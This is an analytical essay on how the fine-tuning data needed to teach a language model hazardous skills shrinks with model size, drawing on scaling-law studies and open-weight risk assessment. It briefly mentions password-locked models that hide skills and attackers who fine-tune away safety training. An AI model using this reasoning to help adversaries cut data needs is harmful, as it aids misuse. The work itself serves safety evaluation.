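# How the data needed to fine-tune a hazardous skill changes as AI models grow

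## Background: fine-tuning, data budgets and the argument in outline

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Businesses use it to turn a general language model into a specialized one, such as a legal assistant or a coding tool. It can also teach a model a hazardous skill, one that would help somebody do serious harm, such as troubleshooting the production of a dangerous pathogen or breaking into a protected computer network. Larger language models often need fewer examples than smaller ones to learn a new task. If that holds for hazardous skills, a skill that takes a large expert dataset to teach today may take only a small one later. An evaluator's failure to teach the skill to one model with a small dataset would then be weak evidence that the next model could not learn it from the same data.

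### How language models are trained

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. A model's size usually means its number of parameters; GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion. The first and by far the most expensive stage of training is pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) experimented with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, in 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each.

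Loss measures the model's error in this process. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.3 if it was one tenth, and zero only if the model was certain. Researchers average this over a whole text. Even an ideal model would have some loss, because no text is perfectly predictable. Lower loss usually goes with better test results, but a small fall in loss can come with a large increase in correct answers or with no increase.

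Supervised fine-tuning applies the same training method to different data. Developers collect examples that each pair a task with a good response, then train the model to make those responses more probable. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning. These questions came to 30 million tokens, only a ten-thousandth of the text used to train Barnett's model.

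Fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's weights, or it can freeze them and train a small added set. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a widely used version of the second approach, low-rank adaptation, which inserts small trainable matrices into each layer. On GPT-3, it cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the graphics memory needed to a third. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models tested. Low-rank adaptation reduces the hardware needed, but does not by itself reduce the number of worked answers people have to write.

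In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way of grading attempts, rather than worked answers. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This suits skills where success is easy to check but hard to demonstrate. For example, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used hacking exercises of this kind to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make OpenAI's model gpt-oss. The "data" here is a set of tasks plus a grader, and the model has to succeed occasionally from the start, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

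*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on either worked answers or graded attempts can draw out a skill that the model already has but does not show, or create one that it lacked. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), which studies models trained to perform well only when given a password, also distinguishes recovering a hidden skill from teaching a new one through very large fine-tuning runs. Drawing out a skill may well take far fewer examples than creating it, so a count of examples means little unless one knows which is happening.

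### Power laws

Scaling laws are regularities, found by experiment, in how a model's performance changes with its size or its training data. Most of them are power laws, in which one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model of 1 billion parameters needs 10,000 worked answers to reach some level on a task, and that the number falls in proportion to model size raised to the power minus 0.5:

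examples needed = 10,000 × (parameters ÷ 1 billion)^(−0.5)

A model with 4 billion parameters then needs 5,000 answers, one with 16 billion needs 2,500, and one with 100 billion needs 1,000. Each fourfold increase in size halves the number of answers needed.

The 0.5 in this example is the substitution exponent, and the amount of data needed depends heavily on it. If it were 0.1, the model of 100 billion parameters would still need about 6,300 answers. Reducing that number to 1,000 would require a model ten billion times the size of the original.

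### Why an assessment has to state its data budget

Leading developers usually test whether a model can do dangerous things before they release it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain how Google DeepMind reasons from such tests. If the model does badly on tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, that is evidence that it lacks the ability to enable severe harm, and the developer can put off costly safeguards. They call this argument an inability case.

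A model that fails at a hazardous task when released may still succeed after further training. The developer of an open-weight model cannot prevent that training, because anyone can download the model's parameters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore recommends that assessors judge such a model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning.

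An assessor who accepts this has to decide when to stop. Shah and colleagues set the target at roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but they concede that there will always be some way to raise the score further, so the work has "no clear boundary".

Experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that the amount of fine-tuning data can change whether a model is judged capable. They tested models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-way multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, where guessing earns 25%. Among models trained before November 2023, scores stayed near 25% unless pretraining had used more than 10²² arithmetic operations. They then fine-tuned the models on questions from other multiple-choice tests and measured their MMLU scores at intervals. After 6,400 examples, scores began to rise above chance at about 5.6 × 10²¹ operations. That threshold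 fell to 1.1 × 10²¹ after 16,000 examples and to 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000. In Pythia, a series of research models that differ in size, this drop is the difference between the version with 6.9 billion parameters and the one with 410 million. An assessor who tested the smaller models without fine-tuning them would have judged them incapable.

Some of that gain in score did not reflect greater skill. Newer models beat older ones of equal pretraining compute by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, but the gap almost vanished when the researchers scored the same questions without the lettered options. The newer models did not know more but were mostly better at the format, which the practice questions probably taught the older models too.

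Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same, sufficient amount of task data before comparing them. This is sound advice for ranking models, but it doesn't establish how much data an assessor should use to judge danger, and a result at one amount doesn't show what a model could do with more.

It is more useful to ask how much data a model needs to learn a skill than whether it can be taught the skill at all, because with enough data the answer to the second question is yes for almost any test. If one assessor fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples and another fine-tunes the same model on 100,000, they can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. A reader who does not know how many examples each used cannot reconcile the two results.

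The budget has to be stated carefully. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists tokens, training steps, computing power and effort among the measures that researchers use for fine-tuning attacks, and finds that results are hard to compare across studies. The budget also depends on the quality of the data, so ten thousand answers by practising virologists are not the same budget as ten thousand textbook paragraphs.

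Most developers of open-weight models fall some way short of this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four criteria for evaluations suited to open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

### Required data and affordable data

Required data is the smallest amount of fine-tuning data with which a given model reaches a stated level of a skill by a stated method. Obtainable data is the amount of suitable fine-tuning data that a given adversary can acquire or write, which depends on whom they can recruit, what they can buy or steal, and how long they can work undisturbed. Data stops being the obstacle when the required amount falls below the obtainable amount, and either amount can change without the other.

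Under the same invented power law, with its exponent of 0.5, a small group would need 10,000 good answers to fine-tune the model of 1 billion parameters and 1,000 to fine-tune the model of 100 billion. If the group's one expert can write 20 good answers in a working day, the first set would take 500 working days, about two years, and the second would take ten weeks.

Adversaries differ widely in what they can afford. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of people who might misuse an open-weight model:

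- ordinary users, who run existing models with published tricks for getting round safeguards;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single machine with tools such as LoRA;
- professional teams, who can retrain all the weights;
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, money and computing power compare with a developer's own, and who hold proprietary data.

The tiers rank actors mainly by engineering resources, which only roughly match their ability to obtain data. A lone biologist with a rented computer may be able to write better training examples in biology than a professional software team. The framework also stresses that the tiers are not independent, because a capable team can fine-tune a model and publish it for ordinary users, who then need no data at all. The data budget that matters may therefore be that of the best-supplied actor who is willing to share the result.

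Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they leave open whether obtaining the training data is a serious bottleneck. If it is not, a fall in the amount of data required makes hostile fine-tuning little easier.

Tse and colleagues expect the computing power and expertise needed to fine-tune the very largest models to keep most actors out, so growth in size could raise one barrier to misuse while lowering another. They also point out that attackers who want to remove a model's safety training can have the model itself write the harmful examples. This works for removing refusals, but it is much less clear that a model can write good training examples for a skill it lacks.

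### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises.

1. Larger models reach a given level on a new task with fewer fine-tuning examples than smaller models do.
2. This holds for hazardous skills, and not only for the tasks on which researchers have measured it.
3. The models open to adversaries will go on gaining whatever causes it.
4. Required data for some hazardous skills will therefore fall below what some adversaries can afford.

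The conclusion is that a negative finding at a fixed data budget does not carry over to later models.

Premise 1, about larger models and new tasks, is an empirical claim that researchers can test by fine-tuning models of several sizes on growing amounts of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues did this in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) and found that pretraining in effect multiplies the fine-tuning dataset.

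The extension to hazardous skills in premise 2 is also empirical, but it is harder to check because the experiment means trying to teach a model something dangerous. It needs separate support because pretraining helps more with some tasks than with others. Barnett explains that a little fine-tuning data improves performance a lot when much of what a model has learned carries over to the task, but that the supply of good task data is the limit when little carries over. Either case could apply to a hazardous skill, and the answer may differ between skills.

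Premise 3 is a forecast. Its wording deliberately leaves the cause open. Larger models have usually been pretrained on more text, and often on better text, so the saving in examples might come from the model's size, the amount of text or its quality. The models available to adversaries include those with downloadable weights, those with stolen weights, and closed models that customers can fine-tune through a paid service. Whether these models keep improving depends as much on what developers release and what governments allow as on the technology.

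The "therefore" in premise 4 also depends on magnitudes, which are an empirical question. The amount of data required can fall for a long time and still stay above a threshold, as the example with an exponent of 0.1 shows. Premise 4 needs an estimate of how much data a particular skill requires, the rate at which that amount falls, and a rough idea of how much data particular adversaries can obtain.

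The conclusion is about what an assessor may infer, and it doesn't need all four premises. Suppose an assessor fails to teach a model some skill with 1,000 examples. If the model's successor might need fewer, the assessor can no longer infer that 1,000 examples would fail there too, whether or not any adversary could gather them. Premise 4 adds that someone could, so the lack of evidence about the successor would matter in practice.

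## What it means for a model to need fewer examples

A learning curve plots a model's performance on unseen problems against the number of examples it was trained on. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines it as an average over many training sets of each size, because the result from any single set can fall well off the trend. The paper distinguishes a learning curve from a training curve, which tracks one run through repeated passes over the same data. To draw a learning curve for fine-tuning, researchers fine-tune fresh copies of a pretrained model on different numbers of examples and test them all on the same held-out questions.

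The required data is the number of examples at which a model's curve first reaches the target score. One model is more sample-efficient than another, for that task and target, if its curve reaches the target with fewer examples. The horizontal distance between the two curves at that score is the number of examples saved. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) measured this distance for two methods of fine-tuning, averaging it over the range of scores that both methods reached. Phrasing the task as a written prompt saved hundreds of examples on average.

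Real learning curves don't always follow a smooth line. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for standard classification problems, contains more curves where performance worsens with extra data, or where the gains at some point grow instead of shrinking, than earlier work had reported. If the amount of data a model needs is read from a smooth line through a few points, it is therefore an estimate.

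### Three ways to need less data

A larger model can reach a target score with fewer examples for three reasons. It may score higher before any fine-tuning. It may gain more from the same examples, which makes its learning curve steeper. Or it may have a higher ceiling, the score it would approach with unlimited data. A model can have some of these advantages without the others, as a table of invented scores shows.

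| Fine-tuning examples | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% |
| 100 | 50% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 65% | 90% |

The smaller model starts higher, perhaps because its developer pretrained it on more text about the subject. The larger model has a steeper curve after the first 100 examples and reaches a higher maximum. To reach 50%, the smaller model needs 100 examples and the larger one about 460 (interpolated between the rows on a logarithmic scale). At 60% they need the same number. At 80% the larger model needs about 6,300, and no amount of data is enough for the smaller one. Someone who compared the two only at 100 examples would wrongly conclude that the smaller model needs less data for targets above 60%.

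Crossings like this are common. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of two classical methods, decision trees and logistic regression, in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Lin, Huang and colleagues found crossings among language models too in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024). They fine-tuned 30 models of 100 million to 7 billion parameters on translation, summarization and a mixture of instructions, using between 200 and 1.6 million examples. In one comparison of four models, a 124-million-parameter model did badly on small datasets but overtook a model twice its size and did best on the full dataset.

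Model size was generally a poor predictor of performance after full fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.36 for translation and slightly negative correlations for the other two tasks. But the 30 models came from many developers and differed in design and pretraining text, so these correlations are weak evidence about what happens when one developer scales up one design.

Lin and colleagues also fitted a formula in which the three advantages appear as separate terms:

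loss = B ÷ (P + D^β) + E

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples. P, which they call the pre-learned data size, stands for what pretraining has already taught the model about the task, and a larger P means a better start. The exponent β sets the steepness. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, so a low E corresponds to a high ceiling. B adjusts the overall scale. Solving for D gives the required data at a target loss L:

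D = (B ÷ (L − E) − P)^(1/β)

Different improvements in a model can reduce the number of examples it needs by similar amounts, so that number alone may not show which improvement occurred. With invented values of B = 100, P = 20, β = 0.5 and E = 1, for instance, a model needs 6,400 examples to reach a loss of 2. Raising P to 60 cuts this to 1,600, raising β to 0.6 cuts it to about 1,500, and lowering E to 0.5 cuts it to about 2,200.

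The formula also accounts for a flat stretch that Lin and colleagues saw at the start of many curves. While D^β is much smaller than P, doubling the dataset hardly changes the sum, so the loss barely moves. Once D^β dominates, the loss falls along the usual power law. The flat stretch was longer for harder tasks. Their method for extrapolating curves did worse when every measurement came from the flat stretch, which is a reason to distrust a forecast based on a few hundred examples that barely changed the loss.

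### When the model needs no examples at all

In the same invented case, required data falls to 100 examples when P reaches 90 and to zero when P reaches 100, because the model then meets the target without fine-tuning. A power law in model size, like the one in the background section, cannot produce this result because its prediction is positive at every finite size. Extrapolating with such a law will therefore predict a small dataset for a model that may need none.

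Once required data is zero, a shortage of expert examples no longer protects against misuse, though a few examples may still be needed to draw the skill out of a model that refuses or answers in the wrong format. Required data is infinite when the target is beyond the model's ceiling. For the same model, required data can be zero for an easy version of a skill and infinite for a hard version.

### The first well-known result

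*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) popularized the claim that larger models need less data. The claim was about pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models from scratch on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text, with sizes from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary), and measured the loss on unseen text. Larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens. The smallest model able to reach a given loss needed almost 100 times as many tokens as a very large one.

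Their formula for the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on a dataset of D tokens, is

loss = [(6.4 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³ ÷ D]^0.103

According to the formula, a model of 100 million parameters needs about 760 million tokens to reach a loss of 3.0, and a model of one billion needs 460 million, a modest saving for a tenfold increase in size. To reach 2.8, they need roughly 6.7 billion and 980 million, a sevenfold saving. The saving is larger at 2.8 because the smaller model cannot get below about 2.76 with any amount of data, and each further gain close to that limit takes much more data. Much of the saving at 2.8 thus comes from the larger model's lower limit on loss. Even an infinitely large model would need about 420 million tokens to reach 3.0 under the formula.

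These findings do not apply directly to fine-tuning. A model trained from scratch has no head start, so it lacks the first of the three advantages. The datasets were also far larger than a typical fine-tuning set. Kaplan and colleagues report that their formula fitted poorly at about 20 million tokens, the smallest amount they tried. A fine-tuning set of a thousand worked answers, each 500 tokens long, would contain half a million. They also measured loss, which may not track skill at useful tasks.

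Later research overturned their advice on how to divide computing power between model size and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the newer advice, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, reaches the same loss with 1.75 to 4 times less computation, depending on scale. The result on sample efficiency is separate, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still reports it. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found a similar result in reinforcement learning. Across models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models learned mathematics from less data, although the advantage grew more slowly above 32 billion.

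### Fewer examples can take more computation

Training computation grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, so a larger model can use less data and still need more computation to train. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.2 times the size that minimizes computation would reach the same loss in 45% fewer steps but with 20% more computation. The extra computation may be worthwhile for an adversary with few expert examples.

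A model can need fewer distinct examples without needing fewer training updates, because examples can be repeated. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model of 7 billion parameters on long worked solutions, mostly in mathematics, coding and general instructions. One copy trained on 51,200 examples once each. Another trained on 400 examples 128 times each, for the same number of updates, and scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

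Part of that gain came from models learning to finish their answers within the length limit. Models trained for a single pass finished only 24% of their answers, against about 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer earns no credit. Improvement stopped once a model had memorized its examples, and a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 29% after 8 passes over 6,400 examples but only 12% after 128 passes over 400. Even so, Kopiczko and colleagues show why the definition of required data should include the training method. An assessor who trains on a dataset only once may conclude that a skill takes tens of thousands of examples when a few hundred, repeated, would be enough.

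### How much the task matters

Required data also varies greatly between tasks, even for one model. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, separately on each of 30 tasks. Most were classification or multiple-choice tasks, in fields such as medicine, law and banking. The training sets had 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 examples. Each run lasted at most 500 steps of 32 examples, so with 50 examples the model could see each one up to 320 times.

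Median accuracy across the tasks rose from 49% without fine-tuning to 67% after 50 examples, 82% after 500 and 94% after 5,000. Individual tasks improved much less smoothly. On some, accuracy jumped at 50 examples, while on others it hardly moved with the smaller training sets and then climbed steeply.

The model's score before fine-tuning did not show whether it would learn a task early or late. On Circa, a test of understanding indirect answers, the model began at 11% and improved almost at once. On a puzzle about tracking objects as people swap them, it began at 20% and improved late. Both scores ended above 90%. Over all 30 tasks, the rank correlation between the initial score and the speed of learning was only −0.31. (A rank correlation of 1 means two orderings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.) When a model fails a test it has not been fine-tuned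 for, an assessor can therefore infer little about how many examples it would need to pass.

Je and Raffel summarize each curve by the area under it, or AUC. They rescale the scores so that 0 is the model's accuracy without fine-tuning and 1 is the best attainable accuracy, taken as the higher of human-level accuracy and the best score observed. The AUC is then the curve's average height over the range of budgets. An AUC near 1 means a handful of examples brings nearly all the improvement, and one near 0 means the improvement comes only at the largest budgets. AUCs for the 30 tasks ranged from 0.165 to 0.770.

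To get from an area back to a curve, they assume the simple shape n^p, with n, the data budget, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The area under that curve is 1 ÷ (p + 1), which gives p = (1 − AUC) ÷ AUC. The rescaling of n is logarithmic. A value of 0.5 means the square root of 5,000, about 71 examples, and not 2,500. For a target y on the 0-to-1 scale, the required number is

examples = 5,000^x, where x = y^(AUC ÷ (1 − AUC))

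RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, has an AUC of 0.500, which makes the exponent 1. The model began at 50% accuracy, and the best attainable accuracy was 85%. A target of 78% would be 80% of the possible improvement, so x is 0.8. Because x is on a logarithmic scale, reaching that target takes 5,000^0.8, or about 910 examples, rather than 80% of 5,000, which is 4,000. The same share of the possible improvement takes about 220 examples on Circa (AUC 0.671) and 2,700 on the object-tracking puzzle (AUC 0.256).

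Measuring an AUC this way takes thousands of labelled examples, so Je and Raffel looked for a way to predict it from 32. For each example, they computed the gradient, the list of small changes to the weights that would most quickly improve the model's answer. If two examples' gradients point the same way, learning one helps with the other, but if they conflict, the model has to learn more case by case. Je and Raffel drew the 32 examples from the tenth on which the model was least confident, and used the median similarity between pairs of their gradients as the predictor. Finding that tenth took up to 2,500 further examples, which did not need labels.

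This predictor had a rank correlation of 0.675 with the measured AUC. A straight line fitted on the other 29 tasks predicted each task's AUC with an average error of 0.086, against 0.391 for a baseline that assumes no improvement until the model has had all 5,000 examples. That baseline is easy to beat, since always guessing the average of the 30 measured values would give an error of about 0.12. Compared with that guess, the line reduces the error by nearly a third. Small errors in AUC also lead to large errors in the estimated number of examples. For RACE, an AUC error of 0.086 in either direction would move the estimate from 910 examples to about 500 or 1,400.

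The method has to be recalibrated for each model family. The slope of the fitted line was 0.545 for Llama, 0.797 for Mistral 7B and 0.526 for Qwen 2.5 14B, and the correlation was weaker for Mistral and Qwen. The method also worked less well on MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. Accuracy on both stayed well below human level even after 10,000 examples, contrary to the assumption that 5,000 are enough. Hazardous skills that depend on broad specialist knowledge may behave more like MMLU and MedMCQA than like Circa.

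The study also doesn't show what happens as models grow. It covers three models from three developers, and its measure would be awkward for comparing model sizes because the rescaling removes differences in where models start and finish. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had the lowest AUC of the 30 tasks and so ranks as the least data-efficient. But the model scored 85% on it without fine-tuning, so it would need no data to reach a target of 80%. A larger model that began with most of a skill could likewise have a lower AUC than a smaller one, because only the hardest cases remained to be learned. A test of whether larger models need less data has to keep the task and the target fixed and vary the size of the model within one series.

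## The 2021 law of transfer: pretraining counted as extra data

In 2021 Hernandez and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran an experiment close to this test. They used one task, predicting the next token of Python code, and varied both model size and the amount of Python training data over four orders of magnitude each. Their fitted formula implies a much larger substitution exponent than the invented 0.5 in the background section. But the formula needs careful reading, because it measures how much Python a model's pretraining is equivalent to, not how much Python the model requires.

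### The experiment

All the models were transformers, the standard design for language models, and they fell into three groups. The first trained on Python from scratch. The second trained on ordinary text (web pages, English Wikipedia and books) before Python. The third trained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, such as C, Java and JavaScript, before Python. The Python data came from public GitHub repositories and totalled 22 billion characters, and the researchers held back 3% of it for testing. Fine-tuning here meant more next-token prediction on raw Python files, rather than training on questions paired with example answers. Each run continued until the loss stopped falling.

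When Python data was scarce, the models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew. A model ten times larger did no better, because the shortage of data limited it. The pretrained models kept improving with size on the same small datasets. In this experiment, size made up for scarce data only when combined with pretraining, presumably because a larger model retains more from its pretraining that is useful for the new task.

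### Reading the benefit off two curves

Hernandez and colleagues expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of Python. In one example, they fine-tuned a text-pretrained model with 40 million parameters on 300,000 characters of Python and measured its loss. They then used the learning curve for models of the same size trained from scratch to find how much Python such a model needs to reach that loss. This amount is the total effective data. Subtracting the 300,000 characters used for fine-tuning gives the effective data transferred, or D_T, which was roughly 300 million characters, or 1,000 times the fine-tuning dataset.

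Like the distances in the previous section, this is a horizontal distance between two learning curves, but here the two models are the same size and only one was pretrained. If D_T rises with model size, pretraining replaces more Python data for larger models. Working out how much Python a larger model needs to match a smaller one takes a further step.

The unit has been useful elsewhere. For example, *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts it to estimate the value of other domains' training data for a given domain.

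### The formula and a worked example

In the low-data regime, a simple power law described the results well:

D_T = k · D_F^a · N^b

D_F is the size of the fine-tuning dataset in characters. N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The other three values come from fitting the formula to the results.

| | Pretraining on text | Pretraining on text and other code |
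|---|---|---|
| k | 19,000 | 210,000 |
| a (exponent of fine-tuning data) | 0.18 | 0.096 |
| b (exponent of model size) | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Take a text-pretrained model of 1 billion parameters and fine-tune it on 1 million characters, perhaps 25,000 lines of code:

D_T = 19,000 × (10⁶)^0.18 × (10⁹)^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 12 × 2,630 ≈ 600 million characters

The model does as well as a from-scratch model of its size would after about 601 million characters of Python. Pretraining has in effect multiplied the dataset by 600. When D_T is much larger than D_F, this multiplier is approximately

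multiplier = k · N^b ÷ D_F^(1−a)

The multiplier shrinks as the dataset grows. For the same model with 100 million characters of Python, it is only about 14. Pretraining therefore helps most when someone has very little data, which is true of most adversaries trying to teach a model a rare skill.

The fit covers more than four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data, but it is not exact. For the model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, the formula gives a multiplier of about 470, while the researchers read roughly 1,000 off the curves. Hernandez and colleagues found the formula by plotting their results, not by deriving it from theory. Their first plots, of effective data against model size, were noisy, and the regular pattern appeared only when they plotted the share of effective data that came from pretraining. The formula could therefore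 fail outside the range of the measurements, even if it summarizes them well.

### Trading model size for data

Suppose the model grows to 10 billion parameters and the dataset stays at 1 million characters. D_T rises by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, to about 1.4 billion characters. Alternatively, hold D_T at 600 million and ask how much less Python the larger model needs. If D_T does not change, then neither does the product of the two powers:

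D_F^a · N^b = constant, so D_F is proportional to N^(−b/a)

The substitution exponent is thus b ÷ a. For text pretraining it is 0.38 ÷ 0.18, or about 2.1. A model ten times the size therefore reaches the same D_T with about 130 times less fine-tuning data (10^2.1). Hernandez and colleagues treat b as twice a, which gives a factor of 100. With the invented exponent of 0.5, the same growth in size would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 3.

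The larger model would need about 7,700 characters, or some 200 lines of code. That is far less than the smallest dataset in the experiment, which had 100,000 tokens, each usually several characters long. A model of 10 billion parameters is also larger than any that Hernandez and colleagues trained, since their largest were about a hundredth of the size of GPT-3. Even within the range of the fit, there is little room to substitute model size for data, because the fine-tuning datasets span a factor of only about 1,000. One tenfold increase in model size reduces the data needed by a factor of 130, and a second would bring the total reduction to a factor of nearly 17,000.

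The derivation holds D_T fixed, but required data means the data needed to reach a fixed level of performance. These differ because D_T compares each model with from-scratch models of its own size. If a small and a large fine-tuned model have the same D_T, they match a small and a large from-scratch model trained on equal amounts of Python. The large from-scratch model will do at least as well as the small one, so the large fine-tuned model's loss is no higher than the small one's. It may therefore need even less data to match the small model's loss, so the saving at a fixed loss is at least as large as the exponent of 2.1 implies.

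Hernandez and colleagues propose a combined formula that gives a rough idea of the difference. It is the pretraining law of Kaplan and colleagues from the previous section, with D_T in place of D, the dataset size. The constants in that law describe web text and count data in tokens. At three characters to a token, a D_T of 600 million characters gives a loss of 3.25 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 3.24 for the 10-billion-parameter model. Letting the larger model's loss rise to 3.25 increases the saving from 130-fold to about 155-fold. The correction is small because the shortage of data accounts for nearly all of the loss in both models. It would be larger if the smaller model were close to the lowest loss that its size allows. These figures are only an illustration, since the pretraining law fitted the from-scratch Python results poorly.

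### How a large exponent can mislead

Pretraining on a mix of text and other code gives an even larger substitution exponent, about 4.0 (0.38 ÷ 0.096). By the same calculation, a model ten times the size could reach the same D_T with 1/9,100 as much Python. Instead of a million characters of Python, it would need 110, or about three lines of code.

The exponent doubled because a, the number b is divided by, roughly halved. Models with this pretraining benefit from size exactly as much as before, since b is 0.38 in both cases. The larger exponent therefore does not show that they learn Python from three lines.

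| Pretraining | D_T at 1 billion parameters and 1 million characters | Effect on D_T of ten times the data | Effect on D_T of ten times the parameters | Saving in data at equal D_T from ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 600 million | × 1.5 | × 2.4 | 130-fold |
| Text and other code | 2.1 billion | × 1.25 | × 2.4 | 9,100-fold |

A small a means that extra fine-tuning data hardly raises D_T. Doubling D_T by collecting more Python would take 47 times as much of it for a text-pretrained model, and nearly 1,400 times as much for a model with the mixed pretraining. Because extra data helps so little, any gain from model size appears to replace an enormous amount of it. The exponent grows without limit as a approaches zero, even if larger models benefit no more from their pretraining than they did before.

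Suppose a is very small and today's model falls just short of the dangerous level in a hazardous skill. An adversary could gather a hundred times more examples and still fail, so the model is safer than its small shortfall suggests. A somewhat larger model might reach that level with a handful of examples, and the data required would seem to have dropped sharply. But the larger model would succeed because of what it learned in pretraining, and an assessor who tracked only the number of examples would get little warning. It is therefore better to estimate a and b separately than to rely on their ratio.

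The ratio is also sensitive to small errors in a when a is small. If the true value of a for the mixed pretraining were 0.116 instead of 0.096, the exponent would be 3.3, and if it were 0.076, the exponent would be 5.0. Between those two values, the saving from a tenfold increase in model size would range from 1,900-fold to 100,000-fold.

Estimating whether more data is worth collecting can be inexpensive. Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on 1% and on 10% of an existing dataset, then fine-tuning models of different sizes on all of it. The results show how much performance depends on data and how much on model size. An assessor with one set of expert examples could run the same test.

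The researchers also propose using *a* to measure how close the pretraining material is to the target, with a smaller value meaning closer. Other programming languages are closer to Python than English is, and adding them to the pretraining data raised D_T by a factor of about 3.5 in the worked example. The researchers still describe this gain as modest and conclude that training on Python itself is far better than training on other programming languages.

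### The low-data regime

The formula holds only in the low-data regime, where fine-tuning data is scarce relative to the size of the model. To set the limit of this regime, Hernandez and colleagues estimate how much Python a model of a given size needs to come within 1% of the loss it would have with unlimited data, then take a tenth of that amount. For example, if a model's loss would be 1.00 with unlimited data and it needs 2 billion characters to reach 1.01, the regime ends at 200 million characters. The limit is approximate because the estimates were noisy and involved judging when two curves had met.

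Above the boundary the fit gets worse, especially for the models with mixed pretraining. One reason is that the learning curves flatten and nearly overlap, so a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in the horizontal distance between them.

An adversary with a thousand worked answers is far inside the low-data regime of any large model, so the upper boundary matters little here. The lower end of the range is more of a problem, because Hernandez and colleagues used training settings designed for large text datasets. These included a 3,000-step warm-up, during which the size of the weight adjustments gradually increases. Each step covers about 524,000 tokens, several times the size of the smallest dataset, and training on small datasets ended before the warm-up did. The researchers tried a few other settings and found no improvement, but they did not search thoroughly. Someone who tuned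 the training for small datasets might need less data than the formula implies.

### Ossification

When fine-tuning data was plentiful, pretraining sometimes hurt performance. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models of about 1 million parameters did better if they trained from scratch than if they pretrained on text first. Some small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have brought them close to their best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, the idea being that pretraining can leave the weights unable to adapt well. When this happens, D_T is negative, which their formula cannot represent. They suggest that the pretrained weights may just be a bad starting point that better tuning could overcome, and they leave open whether large models behave the same way.

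If large models did ossify, longer pretraining could increase the amount of fine-tuning data they need, which would cast doubt on the argument's third premise. Later experiments give some evidence of this, but not under the conditions that matter most for misuse.

Repetition in the pretraining data is one reason pretraining can hurt a fine-tuned model. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports on a model of 800 million parameters. Half of its pretraining data consisted of repeats, and the number of repeats was chosen to do the most damage. After fine-tuning on Python, the model performed only as well as one trained from scratch with 1.6 times fewer parameters. A developer can avoid this by removing duplicates.

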